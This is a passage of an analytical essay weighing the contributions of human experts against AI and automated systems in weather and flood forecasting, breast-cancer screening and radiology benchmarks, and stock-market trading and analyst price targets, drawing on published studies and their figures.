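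Hindsight is a bigger problem for the conclusion that forecasters made the 2025 forecasts worse. They had more than a dozen models, and one of them was bound to be the most accurate. DeepMind's was experimental, and 2025 was the first season in which the center used AI models in its live forecasts. Nobody could have known in June that copying DeepMind's model would produce the best track forecasts.

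In the National Weather Service interview, Hogsett, then the center's science officer, said verification over many storms showed that the official forecast was more skilful than any individual model. That fits the three seasons from 2023 to 2025 if the comparison includes only models that ran throughout, but not the 2025 track forecasts.

### Rapid intensification

The forecasters did best on storms that strengthen very quickly. *Rapid intensification* is a rise of at least 30 knots (about 35 miles an hour) in a storm's highest winds within 24 hours. It is hard to predict and dangerous for people on the coast, who may go to bed expecting a weak hurricane and wake up to a severe one. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025.

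Cangialosi and colleagues found that official forecasts caught a larger share of the rapid intensification episodes from 2023 to 2025 than the models did. The forecasts also had a better critical success index (the same ratio as the threat score for rain), so forecasters hadn't simply predicted rapid intensification more often. In the Atlantic, their wind-speed errors in these cases were smaller than the models' at almost every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts were among the most accurate up to 36 hours ahead, but some regional models and blends were more accurate at longer range.

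This seems to be a real human contribution on an important task. But DeepMind's model didn't run in 2023 or 2024, so the three-year comparison can't show whether the forecasters would have beaten it. The National Hurricane Center's slides, *What the Models Are Telling Us*, report that its forecasters beat "just about all of the models" on the rapidly intensifying Atlantic storms of 2025, so there may have been an exception.

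The model may also have contributed to the forecasters' success. DeepMind says the model helped the center predict that Hurricane Melissa would intensify rapidly and strike Jamaica in October 2025, and Hogsett agreed that AI models had identified the storm's likely track and strength very early. Brian Tang and colleagues at the University at Albany later tested DeepMind's model on 385 tropical cyclones around the world from between June 2022 and May 2026 (described in 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方*, 2026). It was about as reliable as the leading existing tools at predicting rapid intensification, and it raised fewer false alarms. For forecasts more than a day ahead, its overall accuracy was comparable to that of professional forecasters, but it tended to underestimate the peak strength of the most intense storms.

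### The 2026 season

In 2026 forecasters knew from the start that the model was good, so the objection about hindsight applies less to that year's results. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported figures compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center and another co-author of DeepMind's paper. The figures covered storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. The model's track errors were smaller than the official forecast's, by as much as 30% at five days.

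The model's lead may have grown since 2025 partly because of where the storms were. The Atlantic had only ten named storms all year, and just one became a hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The eastern Pacific had 20, ten of which became hurricanes, according to Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026). The combined figure therefore probably gives more weight to the Pacific, where the model was already 22% ahead in five-day forecasts in 2025.

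The model and the official forecast were about equally accurate on wind speed. Both trailed HCCA, an automated blend that weights models by their past performance and corrects their biases. So the forecasters no longer led on wind speed either, at least over the first part of the season.

By mid-October the model's track forecasts were still more accurate than the official ones in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to preliminary figures in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026). The center published its verification of the 2025 season the following March, so its final figures for 2026 are probably some months away.

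In both years, the center's official track forecast would have been more accurate on average if it had issued the model's forecast unchanged. The model's lack of an established record is a weaker excuse for not doing so in 2026 than it was in 2025. The center may have departed from the model partly because accuracy isn't its only goal.

### Consistency between successive forecasts

A model may predict that a hurricane will hit Louisiana in one run, Florida in the next, and Louisiana again in the one after that. An evacuation is expensive and hard to reverse, so forecasters usually move the official track gradually until they are confident that a change is real. Cangialosi and colleagues measure how much forecasts change from one to the next separately from how accurate they are. For Atlantic forecasts four and five days ahead from 2023 to 2025, the official forecast was about as accurate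 as TVCA, a blend of several models, but changed less between forecasts. It was more accurate and more consistent than the GFS and the European model.

Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry writes in a Local 10 article that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. Suppose the newest model run puts landfall 100 miles east of the last official forecast, and the forecaster moves the official track 40 miles east. If the new run is right, the official forecast is off by 60 miles. If the next run swings back, the forecaster has spared people a 100-mile shift east and another back west. This caution can improve accuracy when the jumps are mostly noise, since it works like averaging several runs. It reduces accuracy when the newest run is usually much better than the ones before it.

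Conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias, in October 2026, would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). On 7 October the National Hurricane Center moved its forecast track east, but the track was still west of DeepMind's and HCCA's (EconoTimes, *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East*, 2026). Two days later Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle. Lowry reports that DeepMind's model had predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days in advance. The conventional American and European ensembles predicted landfall at least a day too late.

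Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, gives some support to the forecasters' approach. Its track shifted well to the east in the three days before its closest approach. DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error for the storm, but its predictions of where Lowell would be at its closest approach changed much more from one forecast to the next than the official ones did. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner and with steadier timing. Both findings can be true because the average covers every forecast for the storm, while Franklin was looking at the forecasts for its closest approach.

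Nobody seems to have measured how much of the official forecast's disadvantage comes from this caution, and a single storm such as Lowell can't show it. One could smooth the model's successive forecasts until they were as steady as the official ones, then score them again. If they were still more accurate than the official forecasts, consistency would not explain the gap, and software could provide both accuracy and consistency.

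### Floods in California and Nevada

In a recent case from river forecasting, the system with people in it performed better. The California Nevada River Forecast Center uses what hydrologists call a "forecasters-in-the-loop" system, in which people routinely interpret and adjust the output of conventional river models. In a "forecasters-over-the-loop" system, people supervise an automated forecast and step in only when necessary.

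Tran and colleagues compared the center's real forecasts with those of machine-learning models at 50 places in California and Nevada from 2012 to 2022, at lead times of 1 to 96 hours. Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, reported in May 2026 that the machine-learning models could do better at very short lead times, but their accuracy fell quickly at longer ones. The center's system was generally better at predicting river flow and flood peaks, especially further ahead. Tran and colleagues attribute this to forecasters' ability to recognise model errors and allow for poor input data.

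It was the first study to compare machine learning with a flood forecasting system in use. Earlier studies had mostly compared it with simplified historical simulations, often using daily rather than hourly data, which probably made machine learning look better than it was. The Weather Prediction Center's comparisons have a similar baseline problem, but in these flood studies the weak baseline favored machine learning.

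The study doesn't isolate the human contribution, though, because it compares forecasters using conventional river models with machine-learning models. The team's better results could have come from the forecasters' skill or from their river models. Separating the two would require scoring the same river models without any adjustments. The result does show that replacing the whole system with those machine-learning models would have made flood forecasts worse at most lead times.

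### Weather outside the training record

People might also keep an edge in weather that no model has seen. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) describes how Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with the European Centre's leading physics model on record-breaking events. They used every hot, cold and windy event in 2018 and 2020 that broke a local record set between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 alone, there were about 160,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records.

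Two of the three AI models beat the physics model across all of 2020's weather, but all three did worse than it on record-breaking heat. The results for cold and wind were similar. The AI models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and the more an event exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, said that AI models are relatively constrained to the range of their training data. A physics model has no such limit because its equations still apply at record temperatures.

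No human forecaster took part in the study, so the win for "traditional models" in Tandon's headline is not a win for forecasters. The study shows a weakness in the AI models that a forecaster could exploit by trusting the physics model when a record looks likely, but it doesn't show that forecasters do this or that they would choose the right days. The three AI models were also of an older type that produces a single forecast. Newer ones, including DeepMind's hurricane model, produce a range of possible outcomes and may capture extremes better.

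AI models still have some trouble forecasting extremes in tropical cyclones. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), a paper on a successor to DeepMind's hurricane model, reports small but consistent reductions in track and wind-speed errors. It also found that the new model's range of outcomes for a storm's strength was generally too narrow, even more so than its predecessor's, so it gives too little warning of unlikely but severe outcomes. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found signs that AI forecasts of the winds around tropical cyclones in 2025 had the same fault, and that the predicted winds were too weak.

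Human forecasters make this error too. The official five-day forecasts of wind speed for the Atlantic in 2025 were too low by an average of 8.8 knots. Once people know about a regular error, they can often correct it with software. According to Local 10, the European Centre's own AI model predicted hurricane strength less accurately than simple climatology. In August 2026 the Centre added a lightweight post-processing step to the version that produces a single forecast. In tests on the storms of 2025, this step cut the error in wind speed to about a third of its previous size.

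## Clinical studies of mammograms and other medical images

Weather services score a model's raw forecasts whether or not they issue them, but hospitals seldom record what result a machine would have given without a doctor. Researchers usually have to set up a study to find out. Breast cancer screening suits such studies because it produces many similar images, and researchers can check cancer registries a year or more later to see which women had the disease.

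The studies cover two generations of software, the first of which did not make radiologists more accurate. The second is about as good as a radiologist at picking out suspicious mammograms, so researchers now have to ask what the radiologist adds.

### Computer-aided detection

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection, or CAD, for mammograms in 1998. The software searched each image for features its developers had linked to cancer, such as clusters of tiny calcium deposits and dense lumps. It marked any spot that looked suspicious enough, and a radiologist decided whether the woman needed more tests.

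Nearly all the marks that computer-aided detection (CAD) made on mammograms were false. Lehman and colleagues considered the most optimistic estimate of CAD's benefit, a 20% rise in sensitivity. Radiologists without CAD find four or five cancers per 1,000 women screened, so CAD would help them find about one more. It would also make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks, or two to four per woman. The radiologist would have to dismiss all of those and act on the one mark that pointed to a missed cancer.

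*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) reported that specificity fell by three percentage points at seven clinics that adopted CAD. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase could have been due to chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed. Biopsies rose by about a fifth. The study dates from the early years of CAD, when many radiologists were new to it and clinics still used film, so the software might have done better later.

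Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 129,807 that they read without it. The radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in both groups. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience with it doesn't explain the result. With CAD, radiologists found more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts (1.2 per 1,000, against 0.9 without it), but no more invasive cancers.

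Of the radiologists in the study, 107 read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it, while their specificity was about the same. Sensitivity may have been lower with CAD because they took the absence of a mark as reassurance. In an earlier study by Taplin and colleagues, radiologists were less likely to call certain visible lesions abnormal if CAD had not marked them. But Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the lower sensitivity, because it comes from a subgroup.

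This study did not assign CAD at random, so radiologists may have used it more often on difficult mammograms, which would make it look worse than it was. The researchers adjusted for factors such as age and time since the last mammogram, but couldn't adjust for everything. Comparing each of the 107 radiologists' readings with and without CAD removes differences between radiologists but not between workplaces. Half of the 107 used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms, and the few they read without it may have come from unusual clinics.

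The study is therefore better evidence against a large benefit from CAD than for any harm. Even at the favourable end of the study's margin of error, CAD would have raised overall sensitivity by only about one percentage point.

Earlier studies had made CAD look more useful, partly because some tested whether the software marked the cancers in a selected set of mammograms. A mark helps only if the radiologist believes it, and radiologists have good reason to discount software that marks healthy tissue in most women. Lehman and colleagues cite a large 2014 reader study in which CAD's marks had no influence on radiologists overall.

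In other early studies, radiologists recorded a reading without CAD and then looked again with the marks showing. The marks could help them find cancers they had missed, but couldn't make the first reading worse because it was already recorded. In a clinic, a radiologist who knows that software will check the image may search less carefully from the start, and this kind of study can't detect that.

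None of this slowed the adoption of CAD. By 2012, radiologists in the same research network were using it on 83% of screening mammograms. Lehman and colleagues estimated that it cost more than $400 million a year nationwide.

### The MASAI trial

Newer software uses deep learning, the technique that led the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton to say in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. The software learns what to look for from mammograms with known outcomes. It can also give a whole exam a risk score, which a clinic can use to decide how many radiologists should read the exam.

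In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this method or screening with the AI system Transpara. In the AI group, one radiologist read exams with a low or intermediate risk score and two read high-risk exams, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

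The AI method reduced radiologists' reading by 44% and found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Their main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years of the last round.

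| Result | Screening with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Number of interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether using AI would raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI method therefore passed, but the trial didn't show that it reduces interval cancers. The gain in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031).

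That gain is hard to interpret. Based on the figures in the table, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have gone undetected for at least two years if screening had missed them. Some would have grown until the next screening round, so finding them early may save lives, while others might never have caused harm. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which suggests that many of the extra cancers were clinically important.

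MASAI is strong evidence that radiologists working with AI can do at least as well as two radiologists without it, with much less work. It can't show that the radiologists were necessary, because at least one of them read every exam and no group had AI alone. The trial also had no group in which a single radiologist read without AI, so it can't separate the effect of the AI's marks from the effect of sending some exams to only one reader.

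### Scoring AI alone

ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022, came closer to measuring the human contribution. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of the same 55,581 women, then compared combinations of readers. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported the results.

| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
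| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists. AI and one radiologist together found 15 more than AI alone, an increase of about 6%, and AI with two radiologists found another 8.

If a flag from any reader counts, adding a reader cannot reduce the number of cancers found, so false alarms matter too. AI alone led to 47% fewer recalls than two radiologists. This appears to mean 768 fewer false alarms in the study, or 1,382 per 100,000 women, although AuntMinnie presents the two numbers as a before and after. One radiologist with AI raised fewer false alarms than two radiologists. Adding that radiologist to the AI therefore led to at most about 51 more false alarms for each extra cancer found.

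That may or may not be a good tradeoff, but it is far better than guessing. Finding one of the known cancers by recalling women at random from those the AI had not flagged would have taken more than 2,000 recalls, so the radiologists were clearly seeing something that the AI missed.

Even in the "AI alone" results, radiologists decided whom to recall, at a consensus conference that reviewed the exams the AI flagged. They could dismiss the AI's false alarms, so the fall in recalls is partly due to them. The 269 cancers also include only those that at least one of the three readers caught. Two radiologists plus AI therefore found all of them by definition, and cancers that all three missed are left out of the comparison.

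Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, used a more complete list of cancers. They ran Google's AI system on past mammograms from 115,973 British women and used 39 months of follow-up to include cancers diagnosed between screenings and at the next round. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first radiologist or other specialist to read the mammogram. Its specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2%. Per 1,000 women, the AI flagged about 1.8 more cancers and 8 more healthy women than the first reader.

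Both sensitivities are low because many of the cancers were tiny or absent at the time of the mammogram. The AI's sensitivity was 91.3% when counting only cancers that screening found at the time. The AI was also more sensitive than the human readers' final joint decision.

Some of the AI's advantage may not be real. Its flag counted as correct if the woman's cancer appeared later, even if the AI had marked the wrong place. Among the interval cancers it flagged, it had identified the correct breast in 88% of cases but the precise lesion in only 58%. A clinic that recalled the women whose lesions the AI had not located might have found nothing.

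Kelly and colleagues then simulated replacing the second human reader with the AI. A human and the AI together caught 231 cancers that two humans had missed, and missed 40 that the two humans had caught. Total reading time fell by 32%, even though arbitrators, who settle disagreements between readers, had 60% more reading to do. The simulation can't show how often real arbitrators would have overruled the AI when it was right.

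Comparisons between AI and radiologists depend partly on where the radiologists' readings come from. According to *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI did better than radiologists in studies where the radiologists read a test set. The two were about equal in studies that used the readings radiologists had made at work, on consecutive women in a screening programme. Radiologists reading a test set may lack earlier mammograms for comparison, and no patient's care depends on their answer.

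An older study, described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, has all three of the scores needed to judge a team.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average unaided radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Team | 89.8% | 94.4% |

Adding a radiologist to the AI raised sensitivity by 5.2 percentage points and specificity by 3.1, and the team also outperformed the unaided radiologist. By these figures, screening was in a team phase. The AI cleared the exams it was confident were normal, as many as 63% in one set of mammograms, and a radiologist read the rest with the AI's help. For most women, therefore, nobody had to weigh two opinions. But the study used past mammograms, and its AI was less accurate than the average radiologist. Radiologists may add less to a stronger AI.

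### Exams that no radiologist reads

Elías-Cabot and colleagues (2026) tried a similar division of work in Spain, on the mammograms of 31,301 women. Exams that the AI classed as low risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them. Two radiologists read the others with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% compared with standard double reading. The cancer detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%.

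The rise in recalls was too large to pass the trial's test for being no worse than standard reading. Still, there were about six extra false alarms for each extra cancer detected, about the same ratio as in standard reading. The increases in recalls and detected cancers both came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, a newer method that produces a three-dimensional image, detection and recalls stayed about the same and the workload fell by 65.5%.

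So the clinic could stop having radiologists read about two-thirds of exams and still find more cancers overall. But radiologists might have caught a few cancers that were missed in those exams, and the extra cancers found in the remaining third could hide those losses.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study in which Moshina and colleagues ran an AI system on 30,724 past tomosynthesis exams. Sending a radiologist only the exams that the AI rated high risk would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. This estimate is pessimistic in one way, because it leaves out any extra cancers that the AI might have helped radiologists find.

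If AI takes over reading individual exams, people also have to check and adjust how it performs. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system at 12 London screening sites in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had used data from 2016 to choose its threshold, the score at which it flags an exam. In the first weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers raised the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

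The AI still ranked exams from least to most suspicious as well as before, but the images had changed, so the old threshold was wrong. In the larger study of past mammograms, a newer type of X-ray machine had already raised the AI's recall rate from 6.3% to 10.9%. A person can correct this by watching the recall rate, without reading any mammograms. But small shifts are hard to spot because cancers are rare and the mix of women varies from week to week. In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues call for automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring wherever no radiologist reads an exam.

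### Why AI's advice may not help radiologists

In these workflows, AI mostly helps by selecting which exams a person should read. Giving a radiologist the AI's assessment of the same exam has worked less well. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2023) investigated why. The researchers varied whether professional radiologists reading chest X-rays saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have.

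The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, but showing them the clinical history did. Confident predictions tended to help and uncertain ones tended to hurt, so their average effect combined gains and losses.

Agarwal and colleagues compared how much the radiologists changed their minds with how much the evidence justified. They found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement, and treated it as independent evidence even though they and the AI were looking at the same image.

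To see why the second mistake matters, suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the odds fourfold, which makes the probability about 31%. The AI also reports pneumonia. If its report were independent evidence of the same strength, the probability would rise to 64%. If the AI is only reacting to the same shadow, the probability is still 31%, and a radiologist who counts the shadow twice will be much too confident. The same problem arises when the correlation r is high in the formula for weighting two estimates.

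These mistakes can outweigh the benefit of the AI's advice. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists could learn to avoid them, it was best to give most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI advice. Radiologists who used the same tool for years, outside an experiment, might learn when to trust it. The result is compatible with MASAI, where radiologists could have benefited from the AI's sorting even if they used its marks badly.

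Chatbots add another complication because they can generate arguments for their answers. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reported in August 2026 on a study by Song and colleagues in which people read chest images with advice from a large language model. Good explanations made readers more likely to accept correct advice, but could also lead them to rely on incorrect advice. Expert readers seemed somewhat less likely to be misled by persuasive but wrong explanations.

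### Radiology's Last Exam

The screening systems do one narrow job. General-purpose AI models, which people also use for writing and programming, started much further behind radiologists than these systems did but have been catching up quickly.

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models on 50 difficult cases. Each case had X-ray, CT or MRI images, one correct diagnosis and no clinical history. An exact diagnosis earned one point and a partly correct one half a point. Four qualified radiologists averaged 83%, and four trainees averaged 45%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 30%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29%, and the worst, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 1%.

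GPT-5 sometimes missed obvious abnormalities and sometimes described them correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. In one abnormal chest X-ray, it reported signs of over-inflated lungs but labeled the image normal. At its highest reasoning setting, it took about six times as long as at the lowest, but its score rose only from 25% to 26%.

These figures went out of date two months later, when the same laboratory published *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* on 20 November 2025. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on the same 50 cases through its web interface, and an average of 57% over three runs through its programming interface. It correctly diagnosed an acute appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a blockage of the small bowel. Because the laboratory keeps the cases private, the model is unlikely to have learned the answers in training.

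The test is weak evidence about routine work because the researchers chose difficult cases, only four radiologists took part, and doctors normally know something about the patient. It also didn't pair radiologists with the models, so it can't show whether a radiologist would do better with one.

A second version appeared in 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, nearly matched the radiologists' accuracy. Radiologists still had a clear lead on the main score, which also takes confidence into account, with 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 compared with 758 for the best model, Claude Fable 5.

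For each case, the reader gives a diagnosis and a confidence rating from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know". A correct answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Suppose full points are 10 per case, and two readers are equally good at diagnosis, each getting 120 of the 200 cases right, but the second is much better at judging when not to answer. The first answers every case with full confidence and scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. The second says "I don't know" on 50 of the 80 cases it would have got wrong, answers the rest with full confidence, and scores 1,200 − 300 = 900.

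When AI handles some cases and passes the rest to a doctor, a model that is confident in its wrong answers will keep the cases a doctor most needs to see. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) tested general-purpose models on brain MRI scans and found that their stated confidence did not reliably indicate when a doctor should take over. It cites earlier audits in which models' average confidence in their wrong answers was between 82% and 97%.

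General-purpose models also have trouble finding abnormalities. In *ABRA* (2026), AI agents operated the software that radiologists use to view scans. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed every lesion-marking task when the researchers supplied the findings. When the models had to find the lesions themselves, it completed 2%, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the ten, completed 25%. The agents could use the software well enough, so they mostly had trouble reading the images.

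Several of the models in these tests already have successors, so the gaps may be smaller now. The radiologists' lead on the confidence-weighted score looks especially easy to lose. The laboratory behind the test thinks that several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was already better than the other models at recognising when to hand a case to a person. Developers could close much of the gap by training models to abstain more often, even if they became no better at reading scans.

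## Market data on traders, analysts and automated funds

Unlike a mammogram, which shows the same thing however many people look at it, a share price moves when enough traders act on what they think it should be. A correct forecast can therefore become worthless because others have made it too.

"Trading" covers three jobs. *Execution* means filling buy and sell orders at good prices, *forecasting* means estimating future share prices, and *allocation* means deciding how to divide money among investments. People might still be useful in one of these jobs but not the others.

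### The closure of the New York trading floor

By 2020 the New York Stock Exchange was the only one of 13 registered American exchanges that still had people trading on a floor, according to the University at Buffalo School of Management's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). Even there, about 80% of the volume was electronic. Two groups worked on the floor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020). Floor brokers traded for clients such as investment funds, and their numbers had fallen from about 2,000 to a few hundred over a few decades. Designated market makers had to keep trading orderly in the shares assigned to them, using both computers and their own judgement.

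The exchange closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020 because of COVID-19. Market makers kept working remotely, but floor brokers could not trade. Trading during the closure therefore came close to showing how well the automated system performed on its own.

Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared NYSE shares with similar shares on Nasdaq, which has no floor. Looking only at the NYSE before and after the closure would have shown little, because the pandemic was disrupting every market at the time. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

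effect = (NYSE after − NYSE before) − (Nasdaq after − Nasdaq before).

One measure was the *spread*, the gap between the best available buying and selling prices, which is a cost to anyone who trades. If the average spread rose from 10 cents to 16 on the NYSE and from 10 cents to 15 on Nasdaq, the method would attribute five cents of the NYSE increase to the pandemic and one cent to the closure.

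Spreads did widen more on the NYSE, and pricing errors, which are short-lived gaps between a share's price and an estimate of its value, also increased more there. The University at Buffalo School of Management puts that increase at 2% to 6%. A price that was typically 10 cents off would be 10.2 to 10.6 cents off, which is tiny for one trade but adds up on an exchange that handles several billion shares a day.

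Ringgenberg and colleagues think people who meet in person pass on useful information that algorithms lack. Roesch adds that clients can give a broker some freedom in how to fill an order. *Automated Versus Floor Trading*, an older comparison of the Paris and New York exchanges, also suggested that automated trading might not reproduce all the benefits of floor trading.

The method assumes that NYSE and Nasdaq shares would have moved in parallel if the floor had stayed open. That is questionable for March 2020, because the pandemic affected some industries more than others and the NYSE lists many older companies, such as Boeing and General Motors. Ringgenberg and colleagues also examined two partial reopenings, when a reduced number of brokers returned on 26 May and some market makers followed on 17 June. These dates are useful because they came well after the March panic.

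A more serious objection comes from the closing auction, which sets each share's final price of the day and accounts for more than 10% of trading. Most traders had to submit their orders for the NYSE's auction by 3:50 pm, but floor brokers could enter or cancel orders until ten seconds before the 4:00 close (Hu and Murphy, 2020, *Vestigial Tails?*). The exchange left the brokers' orders out of its published running estimate of the closing price until 3:55.

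With the NYSE floor closed, the auction worked better on several measures. The share of the final volume already matched at 3:55 rose from 56% to 84%, and the gap between the estimated and final prices shrank by about 31%. Nasdaq's auctions did not change much over the same period, and the NYSE's improvements disappeared when the floor reopened.

Some of this improvement was automatic, because an estimate is bound to be more accurate when nobody can add orders at the last minute. But Hu and Murphy also found that the NYSE's closing auction tended to push prices away from their proper level. In their data from 2011 to 2018, about two-thirds of the price change in the auction reversed by the next morning, compared with a third on Nasdaq. Roesch, in contrast, says that auction quality got worse without the floor.

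Hu and Murphy offer another explanation for the wider spreads. The brokers' special access to the auction may subsidize market-making firms with floor operations, which have to quote narrow spreads all day. If so, spreads may have widened because the closure cut off the subsidy, not because the market lost anyone's knowledge. The closure removed the brokers and their privileges together, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

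The exchanges have an interest in whether floor trading helps. Researchers at the NYSE found that spreads widened after its floor closed, while Nasdaq's chief economist argued in Markets Media that Nasdaq's own auctions had coped better in March 2020. Customers may have slightly preferred the NYSE with its floor open. Its market share fell by 2.5 percentage points in the second quarter of 2020 and recovered in June, according to SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened*. Nasdaq lost only 0.3 points, though some trading was also moving off the exchanges.

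Floor brokers therefore probably made a small positive contribution during the day and may have made a negative one at the close. This evidence is about brokers working with computers, since nobody tested brokers without them. The long decline in the number of brokers does not suggest that they were regaining an edge.

### An AI stock analyst

Analysts at brokerage firms publish target prices, their forecasts of a share's price in 12 months. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built an "AI analyst" to make the same forecasts and compared its forecasts with the human analysts' from 2001 to 2018. The final version, published in 2024, has somewhat different figures from the 2022 draft.

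Each time an analyst issued a target price, the AI made its own forecast from information that was public the day before. That information included the company's past prices, earnings and official filings, along with data on its industry and the wider economy. Cao and colleagues deliberately left out analysts' forecasts.

The AI learned from the previous three years of data. If the market had fallen in one of those years, the training period also included the years before the fall. The final system combined a neural network designed for sequences with two models that each use many decision trees. The AI won a comparison if its forecast was closer to the actual price than the analyst's was.

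In the published version, the AI beat the analysts in 54.5% of comparisons, according to Maryland Smith's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024). As with weather forecasts, the result depends on which model the experts are compared with. In the draft, a simple linear model lost to the analysts about 76% of the time. Cao and colleagues also write that they kept improving the AI until they were confident it could beat analysts as a group, so its overall win is not very surprising.

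Analysts tended to do better than the AI on small companies whose shares seldom trade, and on companies whose value lies in research, know-how or other things that are hard to measure. They also did better when a company was deep in debt or its competitors were changing their products quickly. The AI did better on companies that had published many official reports.

The best analysts were about as good as the AI. These were the roughly 7% who had been in the more accurate half of their profession in each of the previous five years, and they beat the AI in 49.9% of comparisons.

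Analysts as a group also seemed to catch up. In the draft, they won 25.9% of comparisons in 2001 and 51.8% in 2010, their best year. This appears to be a strict reversal.

However, a small change in the task changes which years the analysts won. In Cao and colleagues' 2021 draft, where the AI predicted year-end prices instead, it did best in 2011, winning 64.4% of comparisons, and worst in 2013, winning 37.8%. The AI's early lead is also partly artificial, because it used text-analysis methods published in 2011 and 2020, so nobody could have run it in 2001.

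Many of the analysts had access to machine learning by the later years, so they were not unaided experts either. Cao and colleagues examined what happened when data such as satellite images of shops' car parks became available for some companies. Analysts covering those companies improved relative to the AI, but the improvement was significant only among those whose employers had been hiring AI specialists. These analysts seem to have caught up by using AI themselves.

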